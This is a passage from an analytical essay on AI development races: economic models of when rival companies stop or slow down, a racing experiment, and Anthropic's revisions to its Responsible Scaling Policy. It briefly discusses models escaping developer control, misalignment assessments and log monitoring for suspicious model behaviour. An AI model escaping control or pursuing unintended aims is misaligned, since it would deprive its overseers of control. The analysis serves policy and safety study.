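| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. Teams' knowledge of where they stand also makes it more dangerous, which is more surprising. A team without this knowledge only slightly improves its chance of winning with each cut in safety, but a team that knows it is just behind can win for certain with one small cut, so the leader has to cut first.

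This model doesn't include the option to stop. Some team always builds the AI, and each team sets its level of safety once, with no chance to respond to the others. The model helps explain why companies might cut corners, but it doesn't cover a company's decision whether to stop, which depends on what its rivals will do next.

### When a company would stop for its own sake

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can choose to stop advancing their technology. Both advance at the same steady speed until they stop, and neither can restart after stopping. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. It depends on the more advanced company's technology and never falls as that technology improves. A disaster permanently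 ends both companies' profits. If both stop before a disaster, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from their existing technology.

A company that develops its AI a little further raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. It therefore stops once the hazard rate reaches that percentage. For example, if another month of development would raise profits by 5 percent from then on, the company continues as long as the chance of disaster in that month is below 5 percent. The size of the profits makes no difference, because a richer company has proportionally more to gain and more to lose.

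Rivalry leads companies to stop at a higher hazard rate because part of the gain is customers taken from the other company. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, companies that do not compete for market share stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3 per unit of time. Competition adds 0.5 to the proportional gain, and the companies may then continue until the hazard rate reaches 0.8.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both go no further than the point where even a company racing alone would lose more by continuing than it would gain. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither has to keep going out of fear of the other. The argument also works with more than two companies. This is the assurance game without the doubt about what the other will do. It shows that purely selfish companies can stop without a law or a contract, but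 they stop late, and only under generous assumptions about what they know.

### Delay and distrust

In practice, a company may not learn for months that a rival has stopped training. During that time, the company that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing, with each company continuing because the other does. Equilibria in which both stop still exist, but nothing guarantees that the companies will reach one.

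In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing forever is stable only if a company takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. The average race ends in disaster after only one unit. If the delay is shorter than 15 units, a company does better by stopping first, because a safe future is worth 8.5 times as much as the race, so even a modest chance that the rival will notice in time justifies the sacrifice. The example is only illustrative, but it suggests that slow detection alone would rarely keep two companies racing if both fear disaster.

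When each company can learn sooner that the other has stopped, it is tempted instead to stop second, because it gains a small lead before the news arrives. Both may therefore keep racing past the point where they would like to stop. If the news arrives fast enough, the lead is hardly worth having, so they don't delay for long.

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company might be a "crazy" type that never stops. A company whose leaders sincerely believe the danger is imaginary would behave the same way. If each company thinks the other is likely enough to be this type, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both would have been willing to stop.

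As in the assurance game, companies need less trust to stop when they have more to lose from a race. In this example they have a lot to lose, because disaster is very close. With an average delay of two units of time, companies always race if each gives the other less than about a 9 percent chance of being willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together or race forever. As the chance rises above 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely. If each gives the other a 50 percent chance, two willing companies fail to stop at most about 4 percent of the time.

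When trust is low, better monitoring can even prevent companies from stopping together. Suppose each company gives the other about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop. If news that one has stopped takes more than 2.3 units of time to reach the other, willing companies can stop together on an agreed date, since neither can risk waiting for proof. If the news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting for proof becomes the better plan, so both wait and neither stops. Stopping first is the better choice only when the news takes less than 0.56 units. An inspection scheme that shortens a long delay only to the middle range could therefore undo an agreement that had worked without proof.

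These results assume that the danger ends when development does. That fits an accident during the training of a new model better than a model already in use that remains dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh also consider risk that persists after development stops. In that case, a company that stops avoids only the increase in risk, so a severe but constant hazard gives it no reason to stop. Companies that already face a high risk race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

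### Slowing down instead of stopping

A company can also slow down, or pause and resume later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, presents a model in which companies can choose any speed up to a maximum. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of that maximum. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level there is a hazard, which grows or stays the same as the company gets further ahead. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

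A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would make racing equally costly. The outcome depends on how this compares with the growth in profit that companies give up by pacing:

- **Only racing** is stable if the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Both companies expect to earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for disaster.
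- **Racing and pacing** are both stable if it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. The companies prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that always races.
- **Only pacing** is stable if it is above (1 − *g*)α. A leader then does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the values in the paper's examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1 if safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine tenths of that speed. Companies are thus willing to pace at a fifth of the hazard when safety research is faster, because they lose less by waiting for it. Greater patience also favors pacing, since the worst risks of a race come later.

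In one of their examples from the middle region, *g* is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9. Companies that start level are each 16 percent better off pacing together than racing together. But a company with a small lead that slows down until a determined rival has caught up does 1.5 percent worse than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both companies racing if each expects the other to race.

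In the analysis so far, each company sees the other's capability as it develops. In reality, developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a new model goes on sale and rivals learn about it. During the delay, a company that breaks its word can race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot close, because both have the same top speed.

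When the hazard is low, pacing is unstable however quickly secret racing is detected, and when the hazard is very high, pacing is stable however long detection takes. For hazards in between, pacing is stable only if the delay in detection stays within a maximum. With the same profit figures and a constant hazard of 0.9, that maximum is about 0.61 units of time. A company that raced secretly for that long could earn profits 84 percent higher than it would have by pacing, and if detection took any longer, it would gain by cheating.

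Fudenberg and Koh see this as a reason to embed evaluators in AI companies, where they could follow progress on unreleased models. The benefit depends on rivals learning what the evaluators find. Evaluators who report only to a company's board might make the company safer, but they would not shorten the delay that makes cheating profitable.

These results differ from those of the 2013 model, in which information is dangerous, because teams in that model choose only once. They can use what they learn to judge how fast they must go, but they can't later reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. In the newer models companies can respond to each other, so a company has less reason to speed up if it knows others will see it. Both effects could occur at once among real developers. The leader might cut tests out of fear if it learns that a rival is only weeks behind, but it might also pause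 if it has proof that the rival has paused. An inspector who could confirm a pause without revealing how capable the paused model is would keep most of the benefit of sharing information and avoid some of the harm.

### How much a common rule might change

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate dates and probabilities for the race. The model follows three companies from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Companies that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one company destroys what all three have.

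In one model, racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research and cover the distance in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule sets the same research share for every company, at the level that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

The racing figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. He assumed that racing companies devote half of their computing power to research, and adjusted the market's reward for arriving early until companies would choose to do this. The resulting contest gives the leader only a modest advantage, since a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. He also assumed that the prize is worth half of the industry's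 final value and that computing power doubles every six months. He based the rate at which safety research reduces the danger on another AI Futures Project judgment, that strict safety rules would cut the 75 percent to about 40.

The 69 months and the 6 percent are what a common rule would produce if these inputs were right. The rule is also extreme. Companies would spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, and they would make progress only because their computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold over the period. If the rule could delay the end point by no more than a year, the best version would take 30 months and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

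Gan separates two reasons why companies go faster than the common rule would allow. They compete for a prize, so a company can get ahead only at the others' expense, and each counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the other two companies bear the rest. Removing the competition alone would cut the risk from 75 percent to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company first had to count the whole hazard, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the competition would then close only 39 percent of the original gap.

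The order matters because each cause multiplies the effect of the other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that share falls to 44 percent. Whether the prize or the shared hazard does more to drive the race therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, which is itself in dispute.

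The calibration fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates are not limited to the fast race he models. At risks that low, companies would race harder than he assumed, even without a prize, because a selfish company sees little reason to wait.

By Gan's numbers, if a single company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. Gan considers this weak, but 18 percentage points is a lot for one company to achieve alone. With a smaller prize, however, rivals may respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

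Gan's more unexpected result is that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule, without being told to, if they all published their capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of the research it added. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some research secret, and that publishing helps foreign rivals. He also treats the danger as models escaping control, so the result doesn't account for people using published research to do harm.

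Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. He tests a generous case in which audits lead every company to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

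Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their old pace, the risk would fall to 63 percent. In the model, however, the companies speed up because the race has become less dangerous, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Safety improvements still help on balance. In the generous case, they reduce the risk slightly more than one company's complete restraint does, so the Accord could still be useful without a speed limit. Gan's model cannot show whether the audits would work.

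### How people behaved in an experimental race

People may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online to compete as technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

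Unsafe also paid more in every round. A participant who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units, while the rival earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2 units, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. The winner of the race got another 100 units, worth £2, and participants who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for someone who had chosen it every time.

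With the 90 percent maximum, two people who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each over the expected nine rounds, while two who always chose Safe would get 59 each. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat someone who always chose Safe, so the temptation to edge ahead was strong.

Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

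They then searched the data for patterns they had not predicted, so these findings are weaker evidence. The clearest pattern was imitation. In the main regressions, a rival's Unsafe choice in one round roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057) in the type of regression they had planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs.

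The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated chance of choosing it again was slightly higher for those who were ahead.

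If imitation is real, it applies to safe play as well as risky play, since participants were also more likely to play safely after a rival had. That modestly supports the view that rivals would follow a company that slows down. But the participants could lose only the few pounds they had earned in the race, and a setback hurt nobody else. The experiment therefore has little bearing on how executives behave when much of the danger falls on other people.

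### Harm to people outside the companies

In Fudenberg and Koh's work and in Gan's, a company loses only its future profits if humanity goes extinct, just as it would in bankruptcy. So even Gan's common rule is the one that suits the companies best, and the best rule for everyone else could be stricter. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to pace themselves if they took any of society's losses into account.

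The omission greatly changes when a company ought to stop. The company in the earlier example gains 5 percent in profit from each further month of development. If it is worth $1.5 trillion, each month's gain is worth $75 billion. The company continues until the risk of disaster reaches 5 percent a month, and a year at that level would carry a 46 percent chance of disaster. If a disaster also cost the rest of the world $10 trillion, and the company counted that loss, it would stop at about 0.65 percent a month. A disaster that killed everyone would lower the stopping point much further. So a company could follow the selfish stopping rule perfectly and still run a risk that nearly everyone else would reject.

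Some omissions in these models overstate the case for delay. Gan leaves out what customers gain from better AI, and none of the models counts patients whom faster progress might save. Executives who would die in a catastrophe also have more to lose than their shares, so if they believe in the danger, they may stop well before a profit-maximizing company would.

The newer models also assume that companies know the hazard rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies compare it with their profits at every moment, and in Gan's they know how it changes with their speed. Real developers have only tests that are hard to interpret, which can leave them in Karnofsky's grey zone. A company that stops when the monthly risk reaches 5 percent will continue if its staff estimate the current risk at 1 percent and stop if they estimate it at 10. The company usually runs the tests itself, and it profits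 from the lower estimate.

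## How company safety frameworks set a stopping point

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's policy is worth following closely because it originally included a duty to pause and no longer does.

### From test to decision

Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. A model crosses the policy's capability threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it.

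Anthropic's own specialists assess the model. They put the test results and the evidence about safeguards into a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft report. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

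Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the seven directors, usually learn of the decision afterward. They have to approve it only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company's seven founders effectively control the other three seats and can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute about delaying a model. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a long delay would cost the founders heavily.

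For known weapons, Anthropic already has safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it has applied to the relevant models since May 2025. They include the programs that screen conversations, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and controls against the theft of model weights. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least this strong.

The next threshold, which is harder to meet, concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer at this threshold have defenses that would hold against well-funded attackers. That would probably mean security near level four on a five-level scale devised by RAND, a research organization. Anthropic itself promises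 only to extend the ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share what it learns with policymakers.

If Anthropic crossed this threshold without the stronger defenses, its policy would not require it to stop, but the company would have to discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report and explain why it thought the benefits justified the risk. If it cited its rivals' models to defend its decision, it would also have to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

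### How the duty to pause disappeared

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability to levels of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, so it had promised to meet standards, or pause, before it knew what they would be.

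Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but made the tests more flexible. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. The threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own became a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of automatically stricter safeguards. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

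Version 2.2 came out in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that novices were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than from a stolen model. That is plausible, but relaxing a standard in the month the company has to meet it invites suspicion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

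Version 3.0 removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom every company has without writing it down.

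Anthropic replaced the pause with disclosure. Besides Risk Reports, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public reward program combined. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic marked this goal complete on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with reward programs it had run between April and September. The Roadmap can evidently lead to useful work, but Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and missing it would not have delayed any model.

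### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND describes its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

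Anthropic also shares METR's 2023 worry that careful companies would pause while careless ones rushed ahead. It adds that by pausing, a company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that his hope that lawmakers would copy companies' practices never depended on ironclad commitments. A practice can serve as a model even if the company using it is free to drop it. This roughly describes how ASL-3 spread, since some other companies now screen for biological weapons in a similar way.

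Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. One objection is that Anthropic's employees had described the policy as binding, and the text supports their description. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment, and in publishing version 2.0 it stressed that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without safeguards. Its best defense is that it also called the policy a living document from the start. That gave readers fair warning that the details would change, but much less warning of a change to the central promise.

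### Why it is hard to tell when a threshold is crossed

There is no agreed test for "significantly help", so Anthropic ended up in Karnofsky's grey zone. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and trials with volunteers take so long that the company has more powerful models by the time the results arrive.

Such trials also need many people. Suppose that 10 percent of novices can complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks using an internet search, and 15 percent can with a model's help. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need nearly 700 volunteers in each group. Even if the result were clear, people could disagree about whether five extra successes per hundred novices is significant help, since a real weapon is much harder to make than the harmless substitute.

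Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the company can afford the required safeguards, as with ASL-3, whose cost Anthropic describes as reasonable. When the company would otherwise have to pause, the same doubt gives it a reason to continue, unless its own rules require it to prove that the model is safe.

The first version of the policy tried to deal with this by building in a margin. Tests were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six in scale away from the threshold. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. Under Version 3, a developer should instead make a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk, though Anthropic concedes that companies may differ widely about what counts as one.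 In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, the argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Outsiders can criticize this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't give them a clear pass or fail result.

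Putting a number in the threshold does not remove the problem. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, the work of building better models, is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without AI's help, and automation plausibly accounts for a large part of the difference. The baseline rate, without AI's help, must be at least as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without such help.

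Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year's research and computing power together make training nine times more effective, a doubled year makes it 81 times more effective. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI, so the baseline is an estimate. The definition has also changed twice in 2026. In July, Anthropic specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much.

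*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is only 0.03 below two, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline, which nobody can measure. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

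Outsiders have little chance of settling the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, because a company may have to reveal how it crossed this threshold in order to prove that it did.

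### What follows once a company is over the line

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model. He found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

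Under version 2.2, which also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable or stop training. Version 3.4 instead requires it to carry out a plan to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically examine its models for misalignment. If a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and is heavily redacted, it must go to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. These measures could catch many problems, but development can continue while they operate.

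The only remaining duty to delay is in an appendix about competitors, which uses "highly capable" for a model that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
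| "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| "Strong evidence" that one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race, because a rival just behind cancels the first and a single careless rival cancels the second. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would keep developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good. The appendix gives the company more freedom than that, because the first promise lapses as soon as Anthropic lacks clear evidence that its rivals are far behind. Both promises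 also depend only on the automated research threshold, so a model that could help design a new pandemic would not trigger them unless it also crossed that threshold.

The second promise resembles the sensible strategy in the assurance game, which is to stop if the others do. But it commits Anthropic only to matching rivals that are already careful. If every company adopted the same clause, all of them could keep it while none took the precautions. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether any of these situations has arisen.

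At the end of November, Amodei added a small rule that applies regardless of what rivals do. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what qualifies. Two weeks is also short, but it is at least a fixed period that an embedded evaluator could check.

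Other companies had made their safety commitments depend partly on what rivals did before Anthropic did so in version 3 of its framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The framework also called for OpenAI to halt development at the highest level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

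Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to stop developing any model at its highest risk level, which applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta's model could therefore drop out of that level if a rival had an equally capable one. xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on test scores, and aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This target is much easier to check than "significant help", but it measures how often a model refuses, and a patient user may need only one answer. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

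### Whether a promise that its author can rewrite is worth anything

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give earlier notice. In the second part of his review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Some changes have tightened it. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

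A company that can rewrite a promise may still keep it if rewriting it would do the company enough harm. In the prisoner's dilemma table, racing always earns one point more than stopping, so a promise to stop holds only if the company would lose more than a point in trust by abandoning it. Anthropic's rewrite in February drew hostile headlines and angered people who had defended the company, but did not prevent a record stock market listing nine months later. The damage was evidently tolerable, though it might have been greater if the company had waited until a pause was due and then refused.

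Anthropic answers that a promise no company could keep alone misleads everyone who relies on it. That is true of a promise to build defenses that RAND considers impossible today. But the old policy required Anthropic to have the safeguards or pause, and a company can always pause, though it can't keep its place at the frontier if it pauses alone. The real objection to the old promise is therefore that keeping it would have badly hurt the company and, in Anthropic's view, made the world less safe. If Anthropic believed that, it was right to tell people. But this reasoning doesn't show that the replacement had to leave so much to the company's own judgment.

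Some of the weakness is easy to repair. The promises about competitors would be more credible if the Trust or an outside evaluator decided whether their conditions held. A notice period for changes, such as six months, would also help. It would prevent a company from dropping a good rule in the week its model reached the threshold, while still letting it correct bad ones. Neither change would require Anthropic to pause alone in a close race.

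Making a framework legally binding would be a bigger step, and publishing it does not automatically do that. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's AI law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that a company may give regulators one text and act on another. Anthropic says it wants to keep its own policy focused on the worst risks. Under either explanation, the fullest account of what the company intends to do is in its own policy, which it can rewrite.

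## What companies did when caution was costly

Companies can rewrite their policies, so their conduct is better evidence of what they will do than their promises are. A cautious company may add safeguards to a model and release it on time, hold back the release, or stop training the model. Stopping usually puts a company at the greatest disadvantage, because rivals keep improving their models in the meantime.

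Safeguards and delays work best against misuse, since a model that could help novices make a weapon does little harm until they can use it. These measures do much less about a model that might escape its developer's control or speed up the development of more dangerous successors, because such a model is a risk even when only the developer's staff use it.

### Safeguards switched on early

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections switched on, although it had not established that the model needed them. In its announcement, Anthropic called this a proactive decision that let it refine the protections before they became necessary. The decision was less voluntary than that suggests, because the company's policy at the time required the stronger protections whenever it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Still, this is a fair example of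 a company keeping an if-then commitment. Anthropic had also had time to prepare. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began work on the protections because it expected its next models to need them, although its latest model at that point, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not.

The programs that screen conversations needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also relied on more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, for example, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days, which would give the company time to notice. Even with these measures, Anthropic released Opus 4 and went on to train more capable models.

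The protections have lost Anthropic some customers' goodwill. In October 2026 Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticized the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the reply, in which Amodei writes that biologists joke about how much the filters block and that competitors sometimes advertise their models as more permissive. Such advertising is some evidence against the race to the top, because these rivals treated a safety practice as a sales opportunity, but Anthropic has kept the filters for well over a year.

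A safeguard can also be active but incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its screening programs, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still considered the risk low.

### Models kept from the public

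Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model in February 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Most customers had to wait until June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Mowshowitz argues that a normal release of Anthropic's model would have given anyone with a credit card ways to attack every major operating system and browser. He writes that GPT-2 was the only earlier model a developer had at first kept entirely from the public, and that OpenAI released it in stages during 2019 and it turned out to be harmless. He thinks Anthropic did not exaggerate the danger for publicity, because it demonstrated many of the software flaws in public and persuaded the largest technology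 companies to help fix them.

Amodei believes Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. He gives no figure, but for about four months the company could not sell its best model to most of its customers while rivals worked on theirs. A company that cared only about next quarter's revenue would have been unlikely to do this.

The delay did not stop development inside the company. By mid-July, Anthropic had trained two successors to Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the series. Its staff relied heavily on the more capable one, called Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

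METR later sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that the company was developing AI very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because its models were helping. ETV Bharat noted that Amodei published his call for a slowdown while the researchers were still at work.

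A frontier developer that withholds a model may therefore lose less than it seems to. It gives up sales, but it can still use the model to build the next one. People outside the company then know less about the most capable systems in use.

### Interruptions to training

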